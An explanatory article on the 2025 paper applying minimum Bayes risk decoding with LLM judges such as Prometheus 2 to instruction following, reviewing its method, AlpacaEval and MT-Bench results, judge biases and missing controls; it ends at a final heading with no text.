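# Minimum Bayes risk decoding with LLM judges: the 2025 paper by Ian Wu, Seungone Kim and colleagues

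## The paper, its authors and the missing reference answer

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses one output from several that a model has produced for the same input. It scores each output by comparing it with the others and keeps the one with the highest average score. Researchers in machine translation have used it for two decades. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) applied it to large language models (LLMs) that answer users' requests, using a second language model trained to grade answers to do the scoring. Across five of Meta's Llama models, MBR decoding raised scores over the models' ordinary answers by an average of 3.6 percentage points on the test AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.28 points on MT-Bench, which has a scale of 1 to 10. The team then trained models on their own best and worst answers. After this training, a single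 ordinary answer was generally as good as the one MBR had picked before it, and sometimes better.

The six authors first posted the paper in October 2024 and last revised it in February 2025. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, accepted it for 2025 as a Spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of papers. Ian Wu, the first author, and Sina Pakazad worked at the software company C3 AI. Patrick Fernandes, Amanda Bertsch, Seungone Kim and Graham Neubig were at Carnegie Mellon University.

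Kim, the fourth author, began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in September 2024, advised by Neubig and Sean Welleck. Kim's personal website lists the evaluation of language models and AI for science as the main research interests. As a master's student at the Korean university KAIST, Kim was joint first author of the work on Prometheus and Prometheus 2, two open models that grade the answers of other language models. Prometheus 2 is the main judge in the MBR experiments. The authors published no statement of who did what, so Kim can't be credited with any particular part beyond the earlier judge models. Fernandes, Bertsch and Neubig had all published on MBR decoding, and Kim and Neubig on judges, so the team had experience in both lines of research.

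### Language models as judges

Automatic grading is hard when a request has many good answers, as a request for a travel article or advice on a job does. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they give lower scores to good answers that use different words. Human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using a strong language model as the grader instead. Its judge, GPT-4, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other.

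They also found faults in the judges. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. Two of the three judges they tried preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers slightly, though there was too little data to be sure.

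The makers of commercial judges can also change them without notice, and grading on a large scale is expensive. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open model for the same job, using GPT-4 to make the training data. They wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand, each with a criterion and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5, and had GPT-4 expand these to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20,000 instructions to suit the rubrics. For each instruction, it wrote five answers, one meant to deserve each score, with feedback explaining the score. It also wrote an extra top-scoring answer to serve as the reference. The team trained Llama 2 models on the resulting 100,000 examples to write feedback and then give a score.

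In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) kept this collection and built another of 200,000 examples, in which the task is to pick the better of two answers. GPT-4 again wrote the feedback. They trained one copy of a base model on each collection and merged the copies, essentially by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model can do both kinds of grading and did better overall than a model trained on both collections at once.

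Wu and colleagues used Prometheus 2 only to score single answers. The model takes an instruction, an answer, a rubric and a reference answer, and returns an explanation followed by a whole number from 1 to 5. It can also score an answer without a reference. They mainly used the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version and gave it the same general rubric for every question, covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail.

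A single score from the smaller Prometheus 2 is a rough measurement. Kim and colleagues compared the judges' scores with human scores on FLASK, a set of 200 prompts and 2,000 answers. The correlation was 0.545 for the smaller Prometheus 2, 0.555 for the larger one and 0.679 for GPT-4, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The first Prometheus reached 0.449 on FLASK. Its correlation on another set, with 45 rubrics, was 0.897, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882, but some of those questions came from the same procedure as its training data. Scores also vary from run to run. When the team put the same questions to the smaller Prometheus 2 three times, the consistency of its scores (on a scale where 1 means identical) was between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 for GPT-4.

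### The missing reference

The judge's agreement with people depends heavily on the reference answer. Kim and colleagues ran the same judges with and without one on FLASK and BiGGen Bench. BiGGen Bench has 2,840 human judgements and separate criteria for each question.

| Judge | FLASK, no reference | FLASK, with reference | BiGGen Bench, no reference | BiGGen Bench, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
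| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.331 | 0.374 | 0.305 | 0.310 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.425 | 0.545 | 0.403 | 0.455 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.411 | 0.555 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| GPT-4 | 0.616 | 0.679 | 0.554 | 0.599 |

*Correlation of each judge's scores with human scores.*

Every judge did better with a reference. One reason is that the judge can compare the answer with a good one instead of working out the task itself. Zheng and colleagues saw this most clearly in mathematics. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, including on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was shown had misled it. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

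The table also shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model from which the smaller Prometheus 2 was trained, gained much less from a reference than Prometheus 2 did. Every training example for Prometheus 2 included a reference, so it was never trained to judge without one. That probably explains part of the accuracy it lost when the reference was removed, although GPT-4, which had no such training, lost accuracy as well.

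Reference answers help when someone grades a model on a fixed set of questions, because an expert or a stronger model can write them in advance. When a user asks something new, there is no reference, and if a good one existed, the user would hardly need the model's answer. Wu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and so yields one answer, the "ordinary" answer against which the paper measures its gains. A program can instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that repeated runs yield different answers. Best-of-N decoding samples N answers this way, has a judge score each one alone, and keeps the one with the highest score. The judge has to score them without a reference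 answer, which is when it performs worst.

MBR decoding replaces the missing reference answer with sampled answers, called pseudo-references. The judge scores each answer several times, using a different pseudo-reference each time, and the method selects the answer with the highest average score. The idea is that if most of the samples are sound, an answer that compares well with many of them is likely to be sound too.

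A pseudo-reference is a poorer guide than the references used to train Prometheus, however. Kim and colleagues defined a reference as an answer that would earn a score of 5, and GPT-4 wrote them. A pseudo-reference comes from the same model as the answer being judged and may well be worse than that answer. The correlations in the table don't show whether pseudo-references help at all, so that had to be tested by experiment.

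### From translation to open-ended requests

The word "risk" comes from Bayesian decision theory, where it means the expected error of a choice, averaged over the possible states of the world. In translation, the unknown state is the correct translation. A translation system gives each candidate a probability of being right, and MBR decoding outputs the candidate with the lowest expected error, which may not be the most probable one. Suppose a system gives 10% to one odd sentence and spreads the other 90% over dozens of sentences that all mean nearly the same thing. The odd sentence is the most probable single output, but any of the others has a lower expected error.

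*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which Neubig co-wrote, traced the method's use in language processing. Researchers took it up for parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s, and Shankar Kumar and William Byrne applied it to statistical machine translation in 2004. Some systems of that period stored an exponentially large number of candidate translations in a compact graph, so exact MBR needed elaborate algorithms and simple metrics that can be calculated word by word. Interest later declined, then returned with neural translation after Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued in 2020 for MBR over beam search, the standard search for a highly probable output. The newer systems compare a short list of sampled translations, which lets them use almost any metric, including neural networks trained to rate translations. Fernandes and Neubig also worked on this in a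 2022 paper on translation.

Bertsch and colleagues mainly argued that several popular techniques are MBR under other names. The best-known is self-consistency, in which a model works through a problem several times and the most common final answer is chosen. This is MBR with a score of 1 if two final answers match and 0 if they don't. Some ways of combining several models' outputs fit the same pattern, as does range voting, in which every voter scores every candidate and the highest average wins. In MBR, each sampled answer is both a candidate and a voter. Exact matching works for a sum but not for an essay, since two good essays are never identical. Treating self-consistency as MBR suggests replacing exact matching with a score that can compare free text.

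Their own experiments, on summaries of news articles, suggested that MBR improves more than the metric it optimises. Choosing summaries by ROUGE raised the ROUGE-1 score from 43.98 with greedy decoding to 46.89, and raised BERTScore, a different metric based on a neural network, from 88.04 to 88.41. But they warned that MBR inherits the weaknesses of its metric. Earlier studies had found that MBR with BLEU favours short sentences, and that with COMET, a neural translation metric, it makes more errors in names and numbers. The setting that maximised the metric was not the one people liked best. The same warning applies to a language model used as the metric, since it may favour longer text or a particular style.

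Wu and colleagues found that the earlier MBR work they surveyed had not tried open-ended requests or an LLM judge as the metric. A judge has an advantage over ROUGE or BERTScore here because it reads the request as well as the two answers.

### The two tests

AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 single requests, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. For each request, a grader model compares the tested model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means the two models are on par.

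Raw win rates reward length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3% when they changed the instruction from "be concise" to "give as much detail as possible". Their correction fits a logistic regression to the grader's preferences:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

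The model term represents the general difference in quality between the two models, the length term the difference in length between their answers, and the instruction term the difficulty of the request. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Wu and colleagues report the corrected win rates unless they say otherwise. The 0.98 correlation is for rankings of whole models, many of them far apart in quality, so it is weaker evidence about a difference of two or three points between two ways of decoding from the same model.

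MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues created, is smaller, with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up that builds on the first answer. For example, one question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In the MBR experiments, the grader scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a reference, which is the kind of judging MBR is meant to avoid. Because the grader's scores vary, Wu and colleagues took the median of three scores.

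The team used GPT-4o to grade the answers on both tests. OpenAI made both GPT-4o and GPT-4, whose feedback trained Prometheus 2, so any preference the two GPT models share could influence both which answer is chosen and how it is graded. The team also ran a study with human raters to check the automatic results.

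## How the judge picks an answer by comparing samples

### The formula and the procedure

In decision theory, a score that measures how good a choice is goes by the name of utility. Here u(y, y*) is the score from 1 to 5 that Prometheus 2 gives answer y when answer y* fills the place of the reference. For a request x, a language model gives each possible answer y* a probability p(y* | x). MBR decoding treats this as the chance that y* is the right answer to compare with. The expected utility of y is then its average score over all possible references, weighted by their probabilities, and the method picks the candidate for which this is highest:

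ŷ = the y in H that maximises E[u(y, y*)], with y* drawn from p(y* | x)

H is the set of candidate answers, E means "expected value" and ŷ is the answer that the user gets. Nobody can average over every possible answer, so the method uses N samples, y₁ to y_N, to estimate it:

E[u(y, y*)] ≈ (1/N) × [u(y, y₁) + u(y, y₂) + … + u(y, y_N)]

A program could draw a separate set of references, as in some earlier work on MBR, but Wu and colleagues used the candidates themselves. In their main experiments the procedure runs as follows:

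1. Sample 30 answers to the request at temperature 0.3.
2. Give the judge the request, the rubric, one answer to score and another as the reference, and record the score. Repeat this for every pairing.
3. Average the scores of each answer.
4. Return the answer with the highest average.

Temperature sets how much the samples vary. At temperature t, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. At t = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At t = 0.3, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up with 79% and 21%, so the samples stay closer to the model's most probable wording. The average in step 3 is therefore taken over a sharpened version of p.

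Wu and colleagues describe scoring each candidate against "all other candidates", but their formula and algorithm sum over all N samples, including the candidate itself. With 30 answers, including it can change an average by at most 4/30, or 0.13 points. It doesn't affect the ranking if the judge gives every answer the same score when comparing it with itself.

Under the formula, 30 answers require 30 × 30 = 900 judge calls per request, or 870 without the self-comparisons, while best-of-N requires 30. Each pair of answers needs two calls, because scoring A with B as the reference is a different task from scoring B with A as the reference. At 900 calls per request, the 805 requests in AlpacaEval require 724,500 judgements for each model, each with a written explanation, compared with 24,150 for best-of-N.

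Suppose a user asks for a plan for two days in Paris, and a model gives four answers. A and B are sensible plans, and B has more detail. C is sensible but has little detail. D is lively and detailed, but it includes a visit to the Uffizi, which is in Florence.

| Answer | A as reference | B as reference | C as reference | D as reference | Average | Score without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
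| A | – | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 4 |
| B | 5 | – | 4 | 3 | **4.00** | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 3.00 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 2.33 | **5** |

*Invented scores, leaving out self-comparisons.*

MBR returns B. Best-of-N would return D, because the judge missed the mistake in D when it scored D alone. The mistake is easier to catch next to a plan that doesn't mention the Uffizi. D is also a poor reference for the other three answers, which get their lowest scores against it. But it lowers the overall scores of all three, so B stays ahead. The method would likely fail if three of the four plans had included the Uffizi, because the one sound plan would then differ from all the others.

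### Gains on the two tests

Wu and colleagues ran the procedure on the chat versions of five Llama models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 as the judge. They also tried other utilities and some simpler ways of choosing an answer.

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Average change | Average change, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
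| Greedy decoding | 14.4 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | – | – |
| MBR, Prometheus 2 | 17.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 46.0 | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| MBR, BERTScore | 16.2 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 44.0 | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR, ROUGE-1 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 43.7 | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR, SFR-Embedder | 12.1 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 42.8 | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Beam search | 14.8 | 18.2 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 42.4 | −0.5 | −0.09 |
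| Longest of 30 answers | 10.5 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 40.4 | −3.5 | −0.04 |

*AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in per cent, corrected for length. The last column gives points on the ten-point scale of MT-Bench.*

With Prometheus 2 as the utility, all five models improved on both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval gains were between 3.3 and 4.4 points and didn't shrink as the models grew, even though the judge has only a tenth as many parameters as the two largest models. The MT-Bench gains varied more. Llama-2-7B rose from 5.72 to 6.10, but Llama-3-8B rose only from 7.54 to 7.69. On each test, Best-of-N with the same judge gained about half as much on average.

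With MBR, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-7B each outscored the next larger model with greedy decoding on one benchmark but not the other. The 13B model with MBR scored 23.4 on AlpacaEval, slightly above the 70B model's 22.8, but 6.26 on MT-Bench, below the 70B model's 6.50. The 7B model with MBR scored 6.10 on MT-Bench, above the 13B model's 5.90, but 17.7 on AlpacaEval, below the 13B model's 19.0. Using MBR with a smaller model doesn't save computation either, because generating thirty answers with a 13B model takes several times the computation of generating one with a 70B model, even without counting the judge's scoring.

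These models and scores are now out of date. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024, and developers now use other tests. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on the training of a newer model, uses ArenaHard 2.0, a set of 750 demanding requests from real users, and IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions that can be verified. The comparisons between methods applied to the same model are more likely to remain useful than the scores themselves.

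### Other ways of measuring agreement

ROUGE-1, the word-counting metric, does not use the request, yet its gain on AlpacaEval was over a third of the judge's. In another test on the 7B and 70B Llama-2 models, ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, gained 2.0 points, compared with 3.35 for Prometheus 2. So choosing an answer just because it resembles the others seems to help.

Part of this gain could come from sampling rather than from the judge's choice, since greedy decoding involves no sampling. Wu and colleagues also tested single answers from top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.3, which is close to how they drew the MBR candidates, a single answer beat greedy decoding by 0.4 points on the same two models. With p = 0.5, the gain was 1.5 points. Prometheus 2's gain is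 well above both figures, but ROUGE-1's gain on these two models was 1.85 points, little more than that of a single answer with p = 0.5.

The embedding model did worse than greedy decoding on AlpacaEval. Such a model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The utility is the similarity between two vectors. Let a(y) be the vector for answer y, scaled to length 1, and let m be the average of the vectors for all N samples. If the similarity is the product a(y) · a(y*), the average utility simplifies to

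(1/N) × [a(y) · a(y₁) + … + a(y) · a(y_N)] = a(y) · m

MBR then picks the answer closest to the centre of the group. This works well if the good answers are near the centre, but the calculation doesn't measure quality separately. Wu and colleagues suggest that embedding models, which learn to tell passages apart at a high level, miss the finer differences between 30 answers to the same question. SFR-Embedder also tended to pick long answers, which may be why it lost ground on the length-corrected test but not on MT-Bench. Another embedding model, Nomic, gained 1.6 points on the 7B and 70B Llama-2 models, while NVEmbed lost 0.5. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) combined embeddings with ROUGE, so that both meaning and wording count.

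Choosing an answer near the centre of the samples is a particular problem when good answers come in different forms. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The model must reply with either repair steps or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. Of six answers, two give steps, three are emails, and one mixes both. MBR with BLEURT, a neural similarity metric, picks the mixed answer because it partly resembles all the others, although it's the only one that breaks the instruction.

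To measure how common this is, they built 3,000 sets of answers that differed in a known way, such as a sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table. MBR's choice would still have won in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT if it had been compared only with answers of its own kind. One of their remedies is to give every comparison below a threshold the same small score, so that an email isn't penalized further for being unlike a list. With the model OLMo 2 13B and BERTScore as the utility, this raised the win rate against GPT-4o on the first turn of MT-Bench from 76.3% to 90.0%, but slightly lowered the results on AlpacaEval and the two-turn version of MT-Bench. The size of the gain is doubtful, because the grader was the smaller Prometheus 2 and a 90% win rate for a 13B model over GPT-4o is hard to believe, but the example itself is convincing.

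Eikema and colleagues used only similarity metrics and called querying an LLM judge during decoding "computationally prohibitive". But in the router case, a judge that reads the instruction to pick one format can give the mixed answer a low score no matter which reference it compares the answer with.

The remaining methods in the table test simpler explanations. Beam search, which kept ten partial answers at each step, lowered the average score on both tests, so higher probability did not mean a better answer. Choosing the longest of the 30 answers also lowered both averages.

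Universal Self-Consistency, the closest rival to MBR, puts all the sampled answers into one prompt and has the model that wrote them pick the most consistent one. Wu and colleagues needed the newer Llama-3.1 models for this test because 30 long answers didn't fit into the context of the older ones. On AlpacaEval, the 8B model scored 34.2 with greedy decoding, 37.3 with Universal Self-Consistency and 40.2 with MBR. The 70B model scored 42.1, 43.7 and 45.8. Universal Self-Consistency thus achieved about half of MBR's gain with one long call instead of 900 short ones. The two methods used somewhat different criteria, because the Universal Self-Consistency prompt told the model to consider only consistency and ignore quality and correctness, while the Prometheus rubric is about quality.

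### How many samples, how varied, and for which questions

With Llama-2-70B, the AlpacaEval win rate rose with the number of samples and levelled off at about 20. A theory of MBR offers a partial explanation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared the utility of the answer that MBR selects with that of the best possible choice, measuring both against the answers that people would give. With n samples, they proved, the gap is very likely to stay below

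3 × √(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n) × √(d log d) + 2W

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and W measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from people's. For large n, the first term shrinks slowest, and halving it takes four times as many samples. Going from 5 samples to 20 halves it, but going from 20 to 30 cuts the remainder by only 18%. W doesn't shrink with more samples, and errors in the utility add another fixed amount.

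This fits the shape of the curve but doesn't predict where it flattens. The proof assumes that the utility is a product of two embeddings, which an LLM judge's score is not. The constants are also so large that with 30 samples the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap on the scale the authors use.

The plateau may also depend on the judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), best-of-N with the newer judges GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B kept improving with more samples. The gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 samples to 17.2 points with 40. The average quality of the samples hardly changed, so the improvement came from choosing better among them. That experiment used a different selection method and a different grader, but it gives reason to doubt that 20 samples is a general limit.

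Raising the temperature helped at first too, because more varied samples give the judge more to choose from. *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the same point with theorems on the diversity and number of samples, which cover MBR and several other ways of selecting an answer. Above a temperature of 1.0, the win rate fell rapidly because the individual answers get worse, and the judge can't return a good answer if none of the candidates is good.

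The gains also varied by type of request. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the AlpacaEval requests into ten categories and averaged the gains over the five models. Most categories improved, with the largest gains in technical writing, creative writing and recommendations, and smaller ones in coding and mathematics. They suggest that reasoning problems benefit less because few of the sampled answers are correct and the judges may struggle with hard reasoning. Both explanations are plausible, and shared mistakes would add to the problem, since a wrong answer that agrees with other wrong answers can score well. But mathematics makes up only 3.2% of the requests and puzzles 3.5%, or fewer than 30 requests each, so AlpacaEval can't settle how well MBR works for reasoning.

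### Checks on the grader

A higher win rate could mean that MBR picks better answers, or that it picks answers with features that GPT-4o, the grader, favours, most obviously length. MBR with Prometheus 2 chose somewhat longer answers than greedy decoding or best-of-N, but far shorter ones than SFR-Embedder chose. The AlpacaEval figures already correct for length. The MT-Bench figures don't, but always choosing the longest answer didn't raise the average there. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, although useful extra detail may contribute to it.

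Formatting differed little between greedy and MBR decoding. Wu and colleagues found that 30.2% of the two Llama-3 models' answers had neither bullet points nor numbered lists with greedy decoding, compared with 27.8% with MBR. Variety of vocabulary and a standard readability score were also nearly the same. These comparisons wouldn't detect a preference for a certain tone or way of arguing, which is harder to measure.

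In the last check, the team compared the judges with the grader directly. They sampled 30 answers from Llama-3-8B to each opening question of MT-Bench, this time at temperature 0.7. GPT-4o scored every answer without a reference, and the team compared its ranking with the ranking by MBR score. For the six judges tested, average rank correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.14, with 0.12 for the smaller Prometheus 2. The team concluded that the judges were unlikely to be overly biased towards GPT-4o.

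MBR raised the scores GPT-4o gave despite these low correlations. Picking the top answer out of 30 can produce a gain even when the judge's scores only weakly track GPT-4o's. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 30 is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.12, choosing by the judge's score would raise GPT-4o's score by about 0.24 standard deviations. That would match Llama-3-8B's gain of 0.15 points on MT-Bench if GPT-4o's scores for the same question had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which is quite possible on a ten-point scale.

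A low correlation also can't rule out a shared bias, since a gain of this size could come from either a weak shared preference or a weak ability to judge quality. The judges that agreed more with GPT-4o also tended to produce larger gains, which fits both explanations. Human raters can better distinguish the two, and in the team's small study they preferred MBR's answers to greedy ones more often than the reverse.

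## Why comparison with other samples beat scoring alone, and where it did not

MBR and best-of-N both start from 30 sampled answers and can use the same judge. To test whether MBR's advantage was specific to the smaller Prometheus 2, Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on MT-Bench with five more judges. These were the larger Prometheus 2, two sizes of JudgeLM (which another team had trained as a judge from Meta's first LLaMA models) and two sizes of Llama-3, which were prompted to judge without special training for it.

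| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | +0.13 | +0.28 | 0.15 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | +0.24 | +0.39 | 0.15 |
| JudgeLM (7B) | −0.01 | +0.22 | 0.23 |
| JudgeLM (33B) | +0.01 | +0.31 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | +0.10 | +0.28 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | +0.06 | +0.41 | 0.35 |

*Average gain over greedy decoding on MT-Bench, in points, across five answering models.*

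MBR scored higher in all 30 combinations of judge and answering model, by 0.03 to 0.55 points. The 30 results aren't independent, because they share the same 80 questions and the same grader. Still, chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result across judges with different training.

With best-of-N, choosing by JudgeLM's scores was no better than greedy decoding, and the 70B Llama-3 was a slightly worse judge than the 8B one. With MBR, the larger judge in each pair did better. Even with the larger Prometheus 2, best-of-N gained 0.24 points, less than MBR with the smaller one.

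The two Llama-3 models also judged their own answers in this test. MBR raised the 8B model's score from 7.54 to 7.80 and the 70B model's from 8.29 to 8.52, while best-of-N raised them only to 7.60 and 8.35. So MBR can improve a model's answers without a separate judge.

### Two explanations and a missing control

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of comparison. One is that the judges aren't good enough at scoring an answer without a reference, and that even a sampled answer gives them something useful to compare it with. The other is that averaging many scores cancels some of the judges' mistakes.

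How much averaging can help depends on whether the judge repeats the same mistake. Suppose that each score equals the answer's true quality plus an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two scores for the same answer have correlation ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and typically about 1 point, averaging 30 scores reduces the typical error to 0.18 points. If their correlation ρ is 0.5, it only falls to 0.72. The judge scores the same answer every time, so its errors are probably correlated. If it has not learned that the Uffizi is in Florence, it may miss the mistake in most of the 30 comparisons. Changing the reference may make the errors less correlated than repeating the same question 30 times would, in which case both explanations would apply.

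Averaging also breaks ties. Prometheus 2 has only five possible scores, so at least six of 30 answers must share one, and many more probably do because the answers are so similar. Best-of-N has no basis for choosing among answers tied for first place. An average of 30 such scores can take 121 values, so ties are much rarer. This would help even if the references gave the judge no useful information.

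The experiment can't separate these effects, because MBR changes two things at once. It gives the judge a reference, and it gives each answer about 30 scores instead of one. Two of the four possible combinations are missing:

| | One score per answer | Average of 30 scores |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | Best-of-N: +0.13 | No result |
| Sampled answers as references | No result | MBR: +0.28 |

*MT-Bench gains with the smaller Prometheus 2.*

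The more important missing control is best-of-N with each answer's score averaged over 30 reference-free scores, with some randomness in the judge's output. This would take the same 900 judge calls as MBR. Prometheus 2's scores vary from run to run, so the average should be more informative than a single score. If this version gained about 0.28 points, averaging and tie-breaking would be enough to explain MBR's advantage. Most of the advantage would come from the references if the gain stayed near 0.13. Scoring each answer once against a single sampled reference would test the effect of references without averaging. Wu and colleagues left further study of the two explanations to future work.

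Even the full set of controls would not show whether MBR does better because references make the judge more accurate or because averaging over many references favors answers that resemble the group. The second effect can help even if the judge is no more accurate. MBR with ROUGE-1, which counts overlapping words, gained 0.11 points on MT-Bench, close to the 0.15-point difference between MBR and best-of-N with Prometheus 2.

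The prompt for the Llama-3 judges described the reference as the best possible answer from a human expert and included an instruction that a good answer should share its content and style, which encouraged the judges to score resemblance to the reference. Neither Llama-3 judge had such an instruction when scoring without a reference, so some of the large difference for the 70B judge may come from the wording of the prompt.

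### A reward model that did well alone

In one comparison in the paper's appendix, scoring alone did better. The scorer was Starling-RM-7B, a reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a single number for an answer instead of a written judgement. It can't use a reference. Best-of-N with Starling-RM gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.28 for MBR with Prometheus 2 of the same size. It did better on three of the five answering models, most clearly on Llama-2-13B (6.49 against 6.26), and worse on the other two. MBR with the larger Prometheus 2 or the 70B Llama-3 gained more than either, but Starling-RM needs only 30 short calls per request.

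Wu and colleagues give two possible reasons. Starling-RM and Prometheus 2 score about the same overall on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can tell better answers from worse ones, but Starling-RM scores much higher on the chat questions, which are closest to MT-Bench. Starling-RM also gives continuous scores, so it can rank answers that Prometheus 2 would score equally. They propose training a reward model that takes a reference answer as input, so that MBR could combine fine-grained scores with comparison across samples.

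The result shows that a judge doesn't always need a reference to choose well. It also makes it more plausible that ties are part of the explanation, although Starling-RM differs from Prometheus 2 in its training as well as its scoring scale. Another test could remove most ties without any extra calls by keeping the same judge and replacing its whole-number score with the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability it gives each one.

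### Do weak references help a judge?

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured directly how references affect judges. They tested 11 open models on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets, asking each model to pick the answer that people preferred. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the accuracy is the average of the two passes.

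| Reference | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Basic prompt from earlier work | 72.3% |
| None | The team's own prompt | 73.7% |
| Written by the judge itself | Prompt from earlier work | 73.3% |
| Written by GPT-4o | The same prompt from earlier work | 74.0% |
| Written by GPT-4o | Pick the answer more similar to the reference | 77.7% |
| Written by GPT-4o | Explicit instructions on using the reference | 79.1% |

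*Average accuracy of the 11 judges.*

The results of 73.3% and 79.1% came from different prompts as well as different references, so they do not show that a weak reference is almost useless and a strong one very useful. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's references were only 0.7 points better than the judge's own. Most of the remaining gain came from telling the judge to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each answer matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it.

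Another of their tests is closer to MBR because it used the explicit instructions with references from weaker models. Llama-3.1-70B judged 83.2% of pairs correctly without a reference. Its accuracy rose to 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B, a much smaller model, to 85.0% with those from the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, and to 85.6% with those from GPT-4o. For the smaller judge Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 71.0% without a reference to 73.1%, 72.6% and 73.5% with references from the same three models, respectively. A mediocre reference can therefore help a judge, although the benefit may be tiny if the judge is much stronger than the model that wrote the reference.

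References also helped when the judges scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5, as Prometheus 2 does. Average accuracy, measured by whether the answer humans preferred in each pair got the higher score, rose from 67.8% to 73.6%.

These results make it more plausible that sampled answers improve the judge's accuracy, but Shi and colleagues didn't test MBR. Their references came from different models than the answers being judged, whereas in MBR both come from the same model and may contain the same mistake. The judge in MBR also has to rank 30 similar answers, which is harder than choosing between two when people clearly prefer one.

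Their results also suggest that references don't fully explain MBR's advantage. References helped weaker judges most. The 8B Llama-3 improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%. But in Wu and colleagues' experiment, MBR's advantage over best-of-N was larger with the 70B Llama-3 as judge than with the 8B one. If MBR worked only by giving the judge a reference, the stronger judge should have gained less from it. Tie-breaking, resemblance or the prompt probably contributed too.

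Using more references raised accuracy only slightly in Shi and colleagues' tests, from 81.4% with one strong reference to 82.2% with a majority vote over three and 82.3% with five. Voting may help more when the references are poor and have different faults, as sampled answers sometimes do, but nobody has measured this for the judges in the MBR experiments.

### Judges that work out the answer first

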